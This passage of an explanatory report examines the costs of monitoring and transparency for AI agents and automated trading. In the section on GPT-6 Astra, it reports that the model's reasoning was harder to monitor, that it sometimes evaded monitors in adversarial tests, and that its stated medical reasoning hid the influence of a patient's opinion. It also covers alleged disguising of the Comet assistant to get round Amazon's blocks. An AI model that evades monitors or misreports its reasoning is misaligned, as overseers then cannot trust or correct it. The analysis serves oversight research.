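Applying these findings to a large agent would be risky because the study covers one small model, one kind of hint and a habit that the researchers had trained into the models. It also didn't measure speed. Even if the main result holds for larger models, latent reasoning would change who can monitor them. Anyone who receives a chain of thought can read it, but a bank that rents its model cannot probe the model and would have to rely on the provider.

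### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, this question extended beyond small research models. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes how part of GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. With recurrent depth, the model runs the token through the same block of layers several times without producing text between passes, so more of the reasoning happens before each word appears. Kahn cites studies in which models of this type matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

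Astra still writes a chain of thought. In response to the first reports, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning would stay readable. In a post quoted in the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, he wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

OpenAI nevertheless found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter. Astra often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and it wrote nothing or almost nothing more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, the gap was smaller for longer ones.

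The gap did not close everywhere. In one test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning looked like an independent medical argument. Ferreira and colleagues saw much the same in their small model's answers to everyday questions. In such cases, more text would not necessarily help a monitor.

Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but some of this improvement is misleading. In one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that could see everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when the company pushed it to avoid detection in adversarial tests.

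The UK AI Security Institute tested what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. On competition maths, Astra had a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, meaning it solves half of the problems that take people roughly that long. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

Much of this is an improvement for users, because a model that needs fewer words to reach an answer is faster and cheaper. Customers also have no obvious reason to ask for a longer chain of thought, so commercial pressure favours less readable reasoning even without a new architecture. OpenAI has resisted this pressure in one respect, as it currently has no plans to offer a setting that makes Astra answer without reasoning.

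### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to capability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and now a researcher at OpenAI, thinks monitorability fell because the models became more intelligent, not because their architecture changed. In the system card, OpenAI says only that it is confident architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and that it is still investigating the cause.

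*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the fall but doubts that it explains all of it, arguing that the drop is too large to fit the trend from earlier models. It also points out that training by trial and reward reduced this control over the reasoning in previous OpenAI models but increased it in Astra. The essay suggests that, besides recurrent depth, another cause may be that OpenAI accidentally put pressure on the reasoning during training, or that the training data now includes many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

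These are reasons to doubt OpenAI's explanation, but they don't show that recurrent depth is the cause. Astra differs from Sol in several ways, so a fair test would need a version of Astra trained the same way but without the repeated layers. OpenAI's explanation is also less comforting, as the essay notes. A company can reverse a design choice, but if capability itself reduces monitorability, every better model will be harder to monitor.

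Several of the experts Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since rivals might adopt recurrent depth and take it further because it saves money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but Gizmodo notes that it has not defined the limit.

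### Who gets to read the reasoning

Even when a model's reasoning is readable, customers often see only a summary, partly because developers want to keep rivals from copying it. A rival can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a practice called distillation, and the reasoning steps are especially useful for this. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying reasoning in this way. He also points out that obscuring part of the reasoning makes a model harder to distil, so latent reasoning gives developers some of the same protection that summaries do.

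Readable reasoning is valuable to a monitor because it can contain what training keeps out of answers, but people could misuse it for the same reason. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon might work through some of the details before refusing. The bank's agent might write out its rules for checking documents, which a fraudster could use.

Keeping the raw text private may also help keep it honest. A developer that showed it to every customer would be tempted to train the model to make it polite and presentable. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which training against a monitor led models to obscure their reasoning. Pachocki, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, sees a related problem in agents whose reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning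 unsupervised.

This protection makes the model's reasoning harder for the customer to observe. The bank's reviewers would have to trust that a summary had kept the one sentence about the two files. There may also be no summary to read. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to the system card. The institute had intended to rely on them for monitoring in its cyber evaluations. OpenAI monitors the full reasoning, but it looks for misaligned behaviour, which might not include a mistaken assumption about two files.

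Summarising need not add much delay, because a second model can summarise the reasoning in parts while the first is still working. The delay matters mainly if the bank wants its own monitor to read the summary before a payment goes out. Even if the second model starts only when the reasoning is complete, a 100-token summary generated at 100 tokens a second adds one second to 20 seconds of reasoning.

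Developers can also give the raw text to a few outsiders instead of everyone. Investigators outside OpenAI read the agents' chains of thought after the July attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that they had relied heavily on this text, and that it would have greatly undermined their work if the agents had reasoned in internal states instead. This kind of access suits investigations after the event, but it would not help an applicant whose rejection is about to go out unless the bank or its supplier has a monitor reading the reasoning at that moment.

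## Telling other parties that they are dealing with an AI system

Few of the people who deal with the bank's agent will see its reasoning, but the bank can at least tell them that they are dealing with an AI system. This takes almost no time. A spoken sentence lasts two or three seconds, and a fixed line of text in a chat window needs almost no computing. Any serious delay comes from how the other person responds.

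Suppose the agent phones an applicant's employer to confirm her salary, and opens the call by saying that it is an AI system. Some payroll clerks will answer as usual. Others will hang up, and someone from the bank will have to call back the next day. If the disclosure makes one more clerk in ten hang up, the average added delay is

$$0.1 \times 24\ \text{hours} = 2.4\ \text{hours}$$

That is far longer than any of the automated checks would take.

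### A prisoner's dilemma with mislabelled partners

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured how people respond to being told that they are dealing with an AI system. Its 698 participants, recruited online, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in that round by defecting, but two players who both cooperate earn more than two who both defect.

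Each participant played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest:

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 participants | 180 participants |
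| Partner was a bot | 160 participants | 188 participants |

This design separates the effect of how the partner played from the effect of the label. Participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with people, so the bots were slightly better at getting cooperation. Disclosing that a partner was a bot had a larger effect, lowering cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminating the bots' advantage.

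The label made no clear difference in the first round, but it did from the second round on, whether or not the partner had just cooperated. Participants did not become more willing to cooperate with disclosed bots over the 50 rounds. By the end, disclosed bots did about as well as people, but only because cooperation between people had declined.

Disclosure probably lowered participants' earnings too, since those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more. It also affected how the bots played. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, and a lower estimate makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The estimate fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot.

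The researchers also told 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved much like those who knew about the bot but had received no advice. Karpus and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). In their experiments, people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but were more willing to take advantage of them. If distrust is not the main reason people cooperate less with bots, reassuring them will not help much.

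Participants in the game saw only their partner's choices and could not talk to each other, as they would in a phone call to a payroll office. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues warn against generalising to other kinds of disclosure or efficiency. They also suggest that a disclosed bot could sometimes do better than a person. For example, a customer might find it easier to complain to a machine because the complaint would not embarrass anyone.

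### Sales calls, and what has changed since

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment closer to the bank's situation. A financial company in Asia phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, using either employees or a voice chatbot. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When they were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. These customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker if the disclosure came late or if the customer had used AI before.

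Both experiments predate ChatGPT. The finding about experience suggests that people who now use chatbots every day might mind less, but newer studies only partly support this.

Dvorak and colleagues (2024) had 3,552 people play two-player games that measured fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. According to a summary of the study in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), players behaved less prosocially "across the board" when they knew that GPT was making the other player's decisions. This did not happen when they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI system. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 participants each played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. Their opponent was always a language model, but the researchers described it as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. The description affected most measures of cooperation, though 30 participants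 are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision.

The penalty for disclosing that a system is an AI does not appear in every country or task. In a 2025 study by Karpus and colleagues, people in the United States exploited AI partners more than human ones, while people in Japan treated the two about the same. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans messages about public policy, and labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. The penalty may therefore be largest where people can gain at their partner's expense, and smaller where they only judge what they read.

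The content of the disclosure also matters. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* studied simulated markets for expert services, in which customers cannot judge what they need, as with many car repairs. Some experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. These markets worked better than markets with only human experts when customers could see the chosen objective, because customers then avoided the self-interested sellers. The gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. A bank could similarly tell an applicant what its assistant is for, and whether the bank earns anything from the products the assistant recommends.

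None of these newer studies repeats the sales calls with today's customers, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to what a bank would lose now. It would still be rash to assume the loss has vanished.

### How an agent identifies itself to a website

An agent can identify itself to a website in the requests it sends. Every browser request carries headers, short lines of text that describe the request. One of them, the user-agent string, normally names the browser and its version. An agent's developer can put the agent's name there instead, and the site's software can read it before returning a page.

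Any program can send any text in this header, so a scraper can identify itself as Chrome, and a fraudster's program can use the name of a respectable agent. A site can check whether the request comes from an internet address that the agent's company has published, but addresses change and several services may share one.

A signed request gives stronger proof. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general method in 2024 called *HTTP Message Signatures*, and a proposal named Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and agents. It works roughly as follows:

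1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to calculate a signature that covers details such as the site's name and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature.

Someone who copied the signature could not use it on another site or after it had expired. Signing and checking usually take well under a millisecond. Even at a millisecond per request, 200 requests would add only 0.2 seconds to the bank agent's 400-second task.

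Once a site knows which agent is calling, it can tailor the agent's access. It could let the agent read prices but not place orders, limit how many pages it requests per minute, or send it to an interface built for software. If one operator's agents misbehave, the site can block only that operator. However, a valid signature proves only who holds the key, not that the agent works properly or that its user approved a purchase.

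Identification also gives the site power over the agent. A shop that sells its own shopping assistant could use the identifier to turn away a competitor's.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the core of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that Amazon could have used to detect when a user had activated the assistant and to block it.

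In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer alleged that Comet had posed as Google Chrome. He also alleged that when Amazon found a way to block the assistant in August 2025, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get round the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered Comet's identifying string in response.

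Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is shopping so that it can monitor the agent and protect its customers. Kaba pointed to reports that attackers could trick Comet into revealing users' data. He also complained that Comet might miss the best price and did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

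Perplexity argues that the assistant belongs to the user. In court it compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without Apple being treated as the shop's visitor. It also questions Amazon's motives. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's complaint that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. Amazon has a further commercial interest because it launched its own agent products in 2025.

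Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A district judge barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the ban during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place.

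The ruling concerned one kind of access under two hacking laws and did not decide whether agents must identify themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a site from its developer's own servers. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman says that if sites enforce such terms aggressively, ordinary people could be in legal trouble for failing to check whether each site permits their software. He also sees merit in Amazon's position, since the company had made its refusal clear.

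Amazon has since relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December 2026. A federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended case but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling is not a final judgment for either side.

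The Muse episode also shows that an agent can't guarantee itself access by not disclosing that it is an AI. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon detected it anyway, and customers who had sent it to shop saw a notice that it was unauthorised. Hiding also costs the site money. The district judge found that Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. If both sides keep going, the agent's developer has to keep finding new ways to disguise it, and users can't be sure their orders will go through.

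### When identification makes an agent faster

Many websites challenge visitors that behave like software, usually with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. An AI agent may fail the puzzle, or may have to stop and wait for its user. A site that can verify who runs the agent has less reason to interrupt it.

Some companies are building products on this idea. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests so that sites can recognise and admit it. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud division added Web Bot Auth to a browser it rents to agent developers, and advertised it as a way to encounter fewer CAPTCHAs. Amazon's shop, however, uses recognition to keep some agents out.

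These announcements show that the companies expect faster access, but they do not measure how much time an agent saves. The answer must depend on how sites use the information. Suppose an agent has to visit 20 sites, and the figures are these:

| | Unidentified agent | Identified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that challenge it | 10 | 0 |
| Sites that refuse it | 0 | 2 |
| User's time per problem | 1 minute to solve the puzzle | 5 minutes to do the task by hand |
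| Total time lost | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

With these invented numbers, identification makes no difference overall. If only one site refused the agent, the user would save five minutes, and if four did, she would lose ten. A bank that mostly contacts credit bureaus and other business partners should save time, because those partners have agreed to deal with it and mainly need to know that a request is genuine. A shopping agent that compares prices across rival shops is more likely to lose time.

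A site can also favour identified agents by restricting unidentified ones. Chan and colleagues, for example, propose that tool providers refuse agents without an identifier. This would reward disclosure, but it might exclude small developers without a recognised key as well as fraudsters.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that softened the effect in the sales calls. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect.

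The duty to inform people has two exceptions. A provider does not have to tell them what would be obvious in the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty also does not cover systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

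The bank's agent would therefore have to identify itself to the payroll clerk if its voice was good enough for her to mistake it for a person. The duty protects "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it does not seem to require an agent to identify itself to a credit bureau's server or a website when no person is on the other end. It also does not seem to require Comet to identify itself to its user, who knows that she has turned on an assistant, or to Amazon, which is a company.

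California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Users of bots are not liable if they disclose the bot clearly and conspicuously. The law might not cover a bank that let customers assume a chatbot was human without meaning to deceive them, or a sales bot that worked only by telephone. In the EU, the bank's basic duty would not depend on its intentions.

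### Should people always know?

The argument for a right to know starts from how people behave in conversation. They decide how much to reveal, how polite to be and how hard to bargain partly according to whom they think they are talking to. If the bank hides that its caller is a machine, it takes part of that decision away from them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the values at stake as autonomy, respect and dignity. On this view, refusing to deal with a bot is the customer's choice, and the bank's lost sale is no reason to deny her that choice.

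The argument for exceptions starts from the possibility that people might prefer the better result. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants who cooperated more tended to earn more, so the label may have led participants to act against their own interests. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare withholding the label with auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to know who is playing because the knowledge might distort its judgement.

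The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with blind auditions. A blind audition is fairer to the musicians as well as more efficient, but nobody owes a bot fairness. The jury also knows about the screen, whereas a bot cannot ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that let machines deceive them in certain situations.

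Such a policy would be easier to defend where the people deceived are the ones who benefit. The sales calls are a weak case for it because the company gained from the undisclosed chatbot's extra sales, but a sale does not show that the customer was better off. Customers also had the most reason to want to know who was persuading them.

A more modest option is to tell people that they may be dealing with either a person or an AI system. This avoids an outright lie, and Dvorak and colleagues found no loss of cooperation under that kind of uncertainty. But it would probably not satisfy Article 50 for the bank's chat assistant, because the applicant is entitled to know whether her own conversation is with an AI system.

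## Automated trading: where the cost of being seen has been measured

A website can turn away an agent that identifies itself, but a trading algorithm, a program that buys and sells shares, has a worse problem because rivals who can predict its next trade can profit at its owner's expense. Trading algorithms also have the longest record of mandatory monitoring of any deployed systems. Regulators require checks before an order is sent, surveillance while the algorithm trades and, in many markets, publication of completed trades. Because every trade has a price, researchers can measure some of the costs of being observed.

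### Checks before an order leaves

Since July 2011, Rule 15c3-5 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. Before then, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no checks, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

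The rule requires the broker's software to automatically reject an order that would take a customer past a credit limit, has an implausible price or size, or seems to duplicate another order. Each check compares a few numbers with limits the broker has already set, so it can run extremely fast.

The published times come from several kinds of sources. A-Team Insight and WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* report vendors' claims about specialised hardware. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) uses market data to estimate how quickly the fastest traders react to another trader's order. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite the record for trading hardware and a test of a language model in a simulated market. A nanosecond is a billionth of a second.

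| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trading hardware responds to market data with an order | 13.9 nanoseconds | Industry record |
| More than 20 pre-trade checks | Under 100 nanoseconds | Vendor's claim |
| Pre-trade checks for the London Stock Exchange | Under 500 nanoseconds | Vendor's claim |
| Fastest traders react to another trader's order | About 30,000 nanoseconds | Estimate from market data |
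| Language model with 14 billion parameters makes a trading decision | 0.71 to 1.30 seconds | Simulated market |

A delay of 100 nanoseconds is seven times as long as the record response time, but only about 0.3% of the time the fastest traders took to react in the 2015 study. The delay would make no difference to the language model. Language models are far too slow for the fastest trading, and brokers mostly use them to summarise documents and extract information.

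Even tiny delays give firms a reason to skip checks. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. They found that most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which don't stop every mistaken order. However, a check at the exchange slows all traders there equally, so it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage.

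Every exchange in the study, and two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. The best-known case came a year after brokers had to comply with the SEC's rule. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent a flood of orders to the New York Stock Exchange, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The Chicago Fed suggests that a cap on orders per period, a limit on losses or a "kill switch" might have contained the damage.

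Checks can also make a customer miss trades. Suppose a broker gives her a credit limit of $1 million across five exchanges. The SEC allows the broker to set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange so that it can check orders there without consulting the other four, but the broker can't raise one limit when she leaves another unused. She might then be unable to place a $250,000 order even if she hasn't traded all day. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulated market and found that pre-trade checks stopped one model from accidentally trading with itself but reduced its completed two-way trading by about 15%.

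The SEC and some commenters disagreed about the financial cost. The SEC estimated that a broker who outsourced the work would pay about $35,000 to set up the controls and $26,800 a year to maintain them. One commenter expected more than $1 million a year, and another more than $2 million. The SEC's figures were averages, and the agency thought most brokers already had nearly everything they needed.

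### Five seconds to raise an alarm

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, also sets a time limit for surveillance by firms that use trading algorithms in the European Union. A firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Exchanges have the same five-second limit. According to the recital on EUR-Lex, their alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective.

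In the SEC's example, an algorithm would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in the five seconds before an alert. If a supervisor then took 15 seconds to understand the alert and use the kill switch, the total would reach $120 million. Because this surveillance does not block orders, the rules also require checks before orders are sent.

Market manipulation can take longer to recognise, because an analyst may need to compare orders, cancellations and trades over a whole day. The SEC therefore requires brokers to receive reports of executed trades immediately, but lets them look for manipulation and fraud later, as circumstances warrant. One exchange told the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved the price sharply, but not one that slowly built up a position.

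A firm may trade on several exchanges through several brokers, each of which sees only part of its activity. To calculate its total risk, the firm has to combine reports from all the exchanges. In 2012, some exchanges sent these reports within microseconds and others only at the end of the day.

### How other traders use what they see

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 1,000,000 shares. Few sellers will have that many available at once, so its algorithm buys them in ten parts of 100,000. After the first part, other traders infer the plan. They buy shares themselves, or raise the price at which they are willing to sell, and each later part costs the fund one cent per share more than the one before. The extra cost is

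$$100{,}000 \times \$0.01 \times (0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 9) = \$45{,}000$$

The fund pays an average of 4.5 cents more per share because others know what trades it is about to make, even though the algorithm worked correctly and nobody delayed it.

The cost depends heavily on when the others discover the plan. If they worked it out only after the fifth part, the next five parts would cost between one and five cents more per share, and the total extra cost would fall to $15,000. In a real market, the price would probably rise somewhat even if nobody guessed the plan, because the fund would use up the cheapest offers first. The cost of exposure includes only the rise beyond that.

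The broker has to see the fund's orders to check them, which worried some customers when the SEC drafted its rule. The SEC replied that only the broker's surveillance staff need to receive the immediate reports, and that brokers must keep the information confidential.

### What happened when US bond trades became public

Publishing trade prices helps some traders and exposes others, and the US corporate bond market provides some of the best evidence on both effects. Investors mostly buy these bonds from dealers instead of on an exchange, and they used to have little idea what others had paid. In July 2002, the industry's self-regulator launched TRACE, a system that collects dealers' reports of trades and publishes the prices. Dealers had 75 minutes to report a trade at first, and 15 minutes by July 2005. Because TRACE began publishing prices for different groups of bonds at different times,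 researchers could compare bonds whose prices were published with bonds whose prices were not.

Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, studied insurance companies' trades before and after TRACE launched. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose prices TRACE published and by about 20% for other bonds. Costs may have fallen for the other bonds because investors could use the published prices to judge a fair price for similar bonds. Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007), in *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, used a complete record of trades from January 2003 to January 2005 and also found that a bond's trading costs fell when TRACE began to publish its prices.

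The results for large trades are mixed. Bessembinder and colleagues found bigger savings on larger trades. *Transparency and Liquidity* (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, 2007) compared 120 medium-rated bonds, whose prices became public in 2003, with similar bonds whose prices did not. Costs fell for most trade sizes but not for very large trades, and publishing prices had no effect on the cost of trading bonds that rarely changed hands.

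These studies can measure only the trades that took place. If a dealer refuses to buy $20 million of bonds because rivals would soon learn of the purchase and lower their bids, no cost appears in the data. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) also measured the amount of trading. In the last group of bonds whose trades became public, mostly risky high-yield bonds, daily price variation fell by 24.7% and trading activity fell by 41.3%. The drop in activity is consistent with dealers becoming less willing to hold these bonds, but it doesn't prove that they did, since better-informed investors may also have traded less.

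Bessembinder and Maxwell (2008), in *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, report that dealers and their customers complained that dealers had become reluctant to keep an inventory of bonds. Ordinary investors probably gained from TRACE overall, while the loss fell mainly on those who needed a dealer to take on a large or risky position. TRACE gave large trades some protection by hiding their exact size. For example, it showed any trade in investment-grade bonds above $5 million only as more than $5 million.

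### Publishing large trades later

The EU gives large trades more protection by letting dealers publish some details late, a practice called deferral. The price and the volume can be delayed for different lengths of time. Publishing the price early helps other investors judge what a bond is worth, while withholding the volume makes it harder for them to tell how many bonds the dealer still has to sell.

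In December 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) announced a report proposing new deferrals for bonds (ESMA, 2024). According to the law firm Ashurst, ESMA's revision moved publication of the price from the end of the trading day to one day after the trade for one category of large trades, and to two days after for another. For structured finance products, such as bonds backed by bundles of loans, ESMA proposed delaying publication of the price by two days and the volume by two weeks.

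ICMA (2025), a bond market trade association, objected strongly to the two-day price delay for structured products. It pointed out that only institutions trade them, that buyers and sellers are scarce, and that the UK was about to stop requiring publication of off-venue trades in these products. Its members have an interest in keeping their positions private, but the objection is consistent with the TRACE evidence that publication may do the most harm where few people trade.

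Under ESMA's latest revision for bonds, dealers have been able since 4 May 2026 to withhold the volume of medium-sized trades in one group of liquid government bonds until the end of the trading day (ESMA, 2026). ESMA has also proposed new deferrals for derivatives (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA MiFIR Review Final Report on transparency for derivatives, package orders*, 2025). According to Linklaters' *ESMA final report on derivatives transparency, package orders*, some smaller trades in credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, could have longer delays than ESMA first suggested.

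If the pension fund were buying bonds, hiding the volume until evening would help only if the fund finished buying that day. Rivals could still notice the price rising, though they would be less sure why.

### Trades that are visible before they happen

On many public blockchains, rivals can see a trader's planned trade before it happens, rather than having to infer it from past trades. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a transaction normally waits in a public pool until one of these computers adds it to the next batch, called a block. Anyone can read the pool, and the order of transactions within a block affects the price each trader gets.

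This makes "sandwich attacks" possible:

1. A bot finds a pending order to buy a token, a digital asset that people trade on the blockchain.
2. The bot buys the token first, which pushes up the price.
3. The victim's order goes through at the higher price and pushes the price up further.
4. The bot sells what it bought and keeps the difference.

Front-running means buying ahead of a known order. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a case from 10 May 2025 in which a trader spent 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO and received about 157 million tokens. Without the front-running, he would have received 167 million, about 6% more. The attacker made roughly $128 before costs. Such attacks averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

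### Who can see a private transaction

Traders can avoid the public pool by sending their transactions privately to the computers that assemble blocks. Some blockchains have no public pool, and others process transactions in order of arrival so that nobody can pay to go first. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked for sandwich attacks on transactions protected in these ways on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026.

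| Blockchain | Protection | Attacks found | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Only a few upcoming block producers receive a transaction | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Public pool, but first come, first served | 38,567 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum | Private submission | 30,607 | $255,000 |
| Base | Private queue with one operator | 1,889 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | Private queue with one operator | 0 | None |
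| Monad | Only a few upcoming block producers receive a transaction | 0 | None |

The two blockchains with no attacks use much the same designs as Base and Solana, so design alone doesn't explain the differences. Monad was also less than a year old. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) likewise found no sustained or economically meaningful attacks on several Ethereum-based networks with private queues. It also reports that simple detection methods exaggerate the problem, since over 95% of the patterns they flagged made no economic sense as attacks.

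Counts for Ethereum also depend on the method. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024, which cost victims about $409,000 and earned attackers $294,000. Those earnings are nearly half of the $622,000, before fees, that Heimbach and colleagues found for three years. Their total includes only bots that attacked persistently.

Private submission limits who can see a transaction, but the trader has to trust those who still can. On Ethereum, many private transactions go through auctions. Approved traders see some or all of a transaction's details and bid for the right to trade immediately after it, and part of the proceeds goes back to the user. About 63% of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues found had used at least one of these auctions. Some auctions hide details or mix in decoy transactions, but a bidder who watches two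 auctions can match their records and recover information that neither reveals alone. This was possible for many of the victims, but the study does not show that the attackers did it.

Closing one leak on Solana did not stop the attacks. Early on, half of them occurred in blocks from producers with an unusually high share of attacks. After several rounds of penalties for suspect producers, the proportion fell to 2%, but there were still about 20,000 attacks a day. By then, the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Of the attacked transactions from one app's users, 98.5% carried an anti-front-running instruction that the app had added. The instruction covered only one route to the block producer, and most of these attacks seem to have used another.

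On Base, one bot apparently attacked traders without seeing their orders. Three accounts bought a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times, and the bot placed its own trades around the expected purchase. About half its attacks succeeded, and it made $206 before fees. Guessing was much less profitable than seeing the orders, but the case shows that hiding orders can't fully protect a program with a predictable routine.

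### What secrecy costs in delay and oversight

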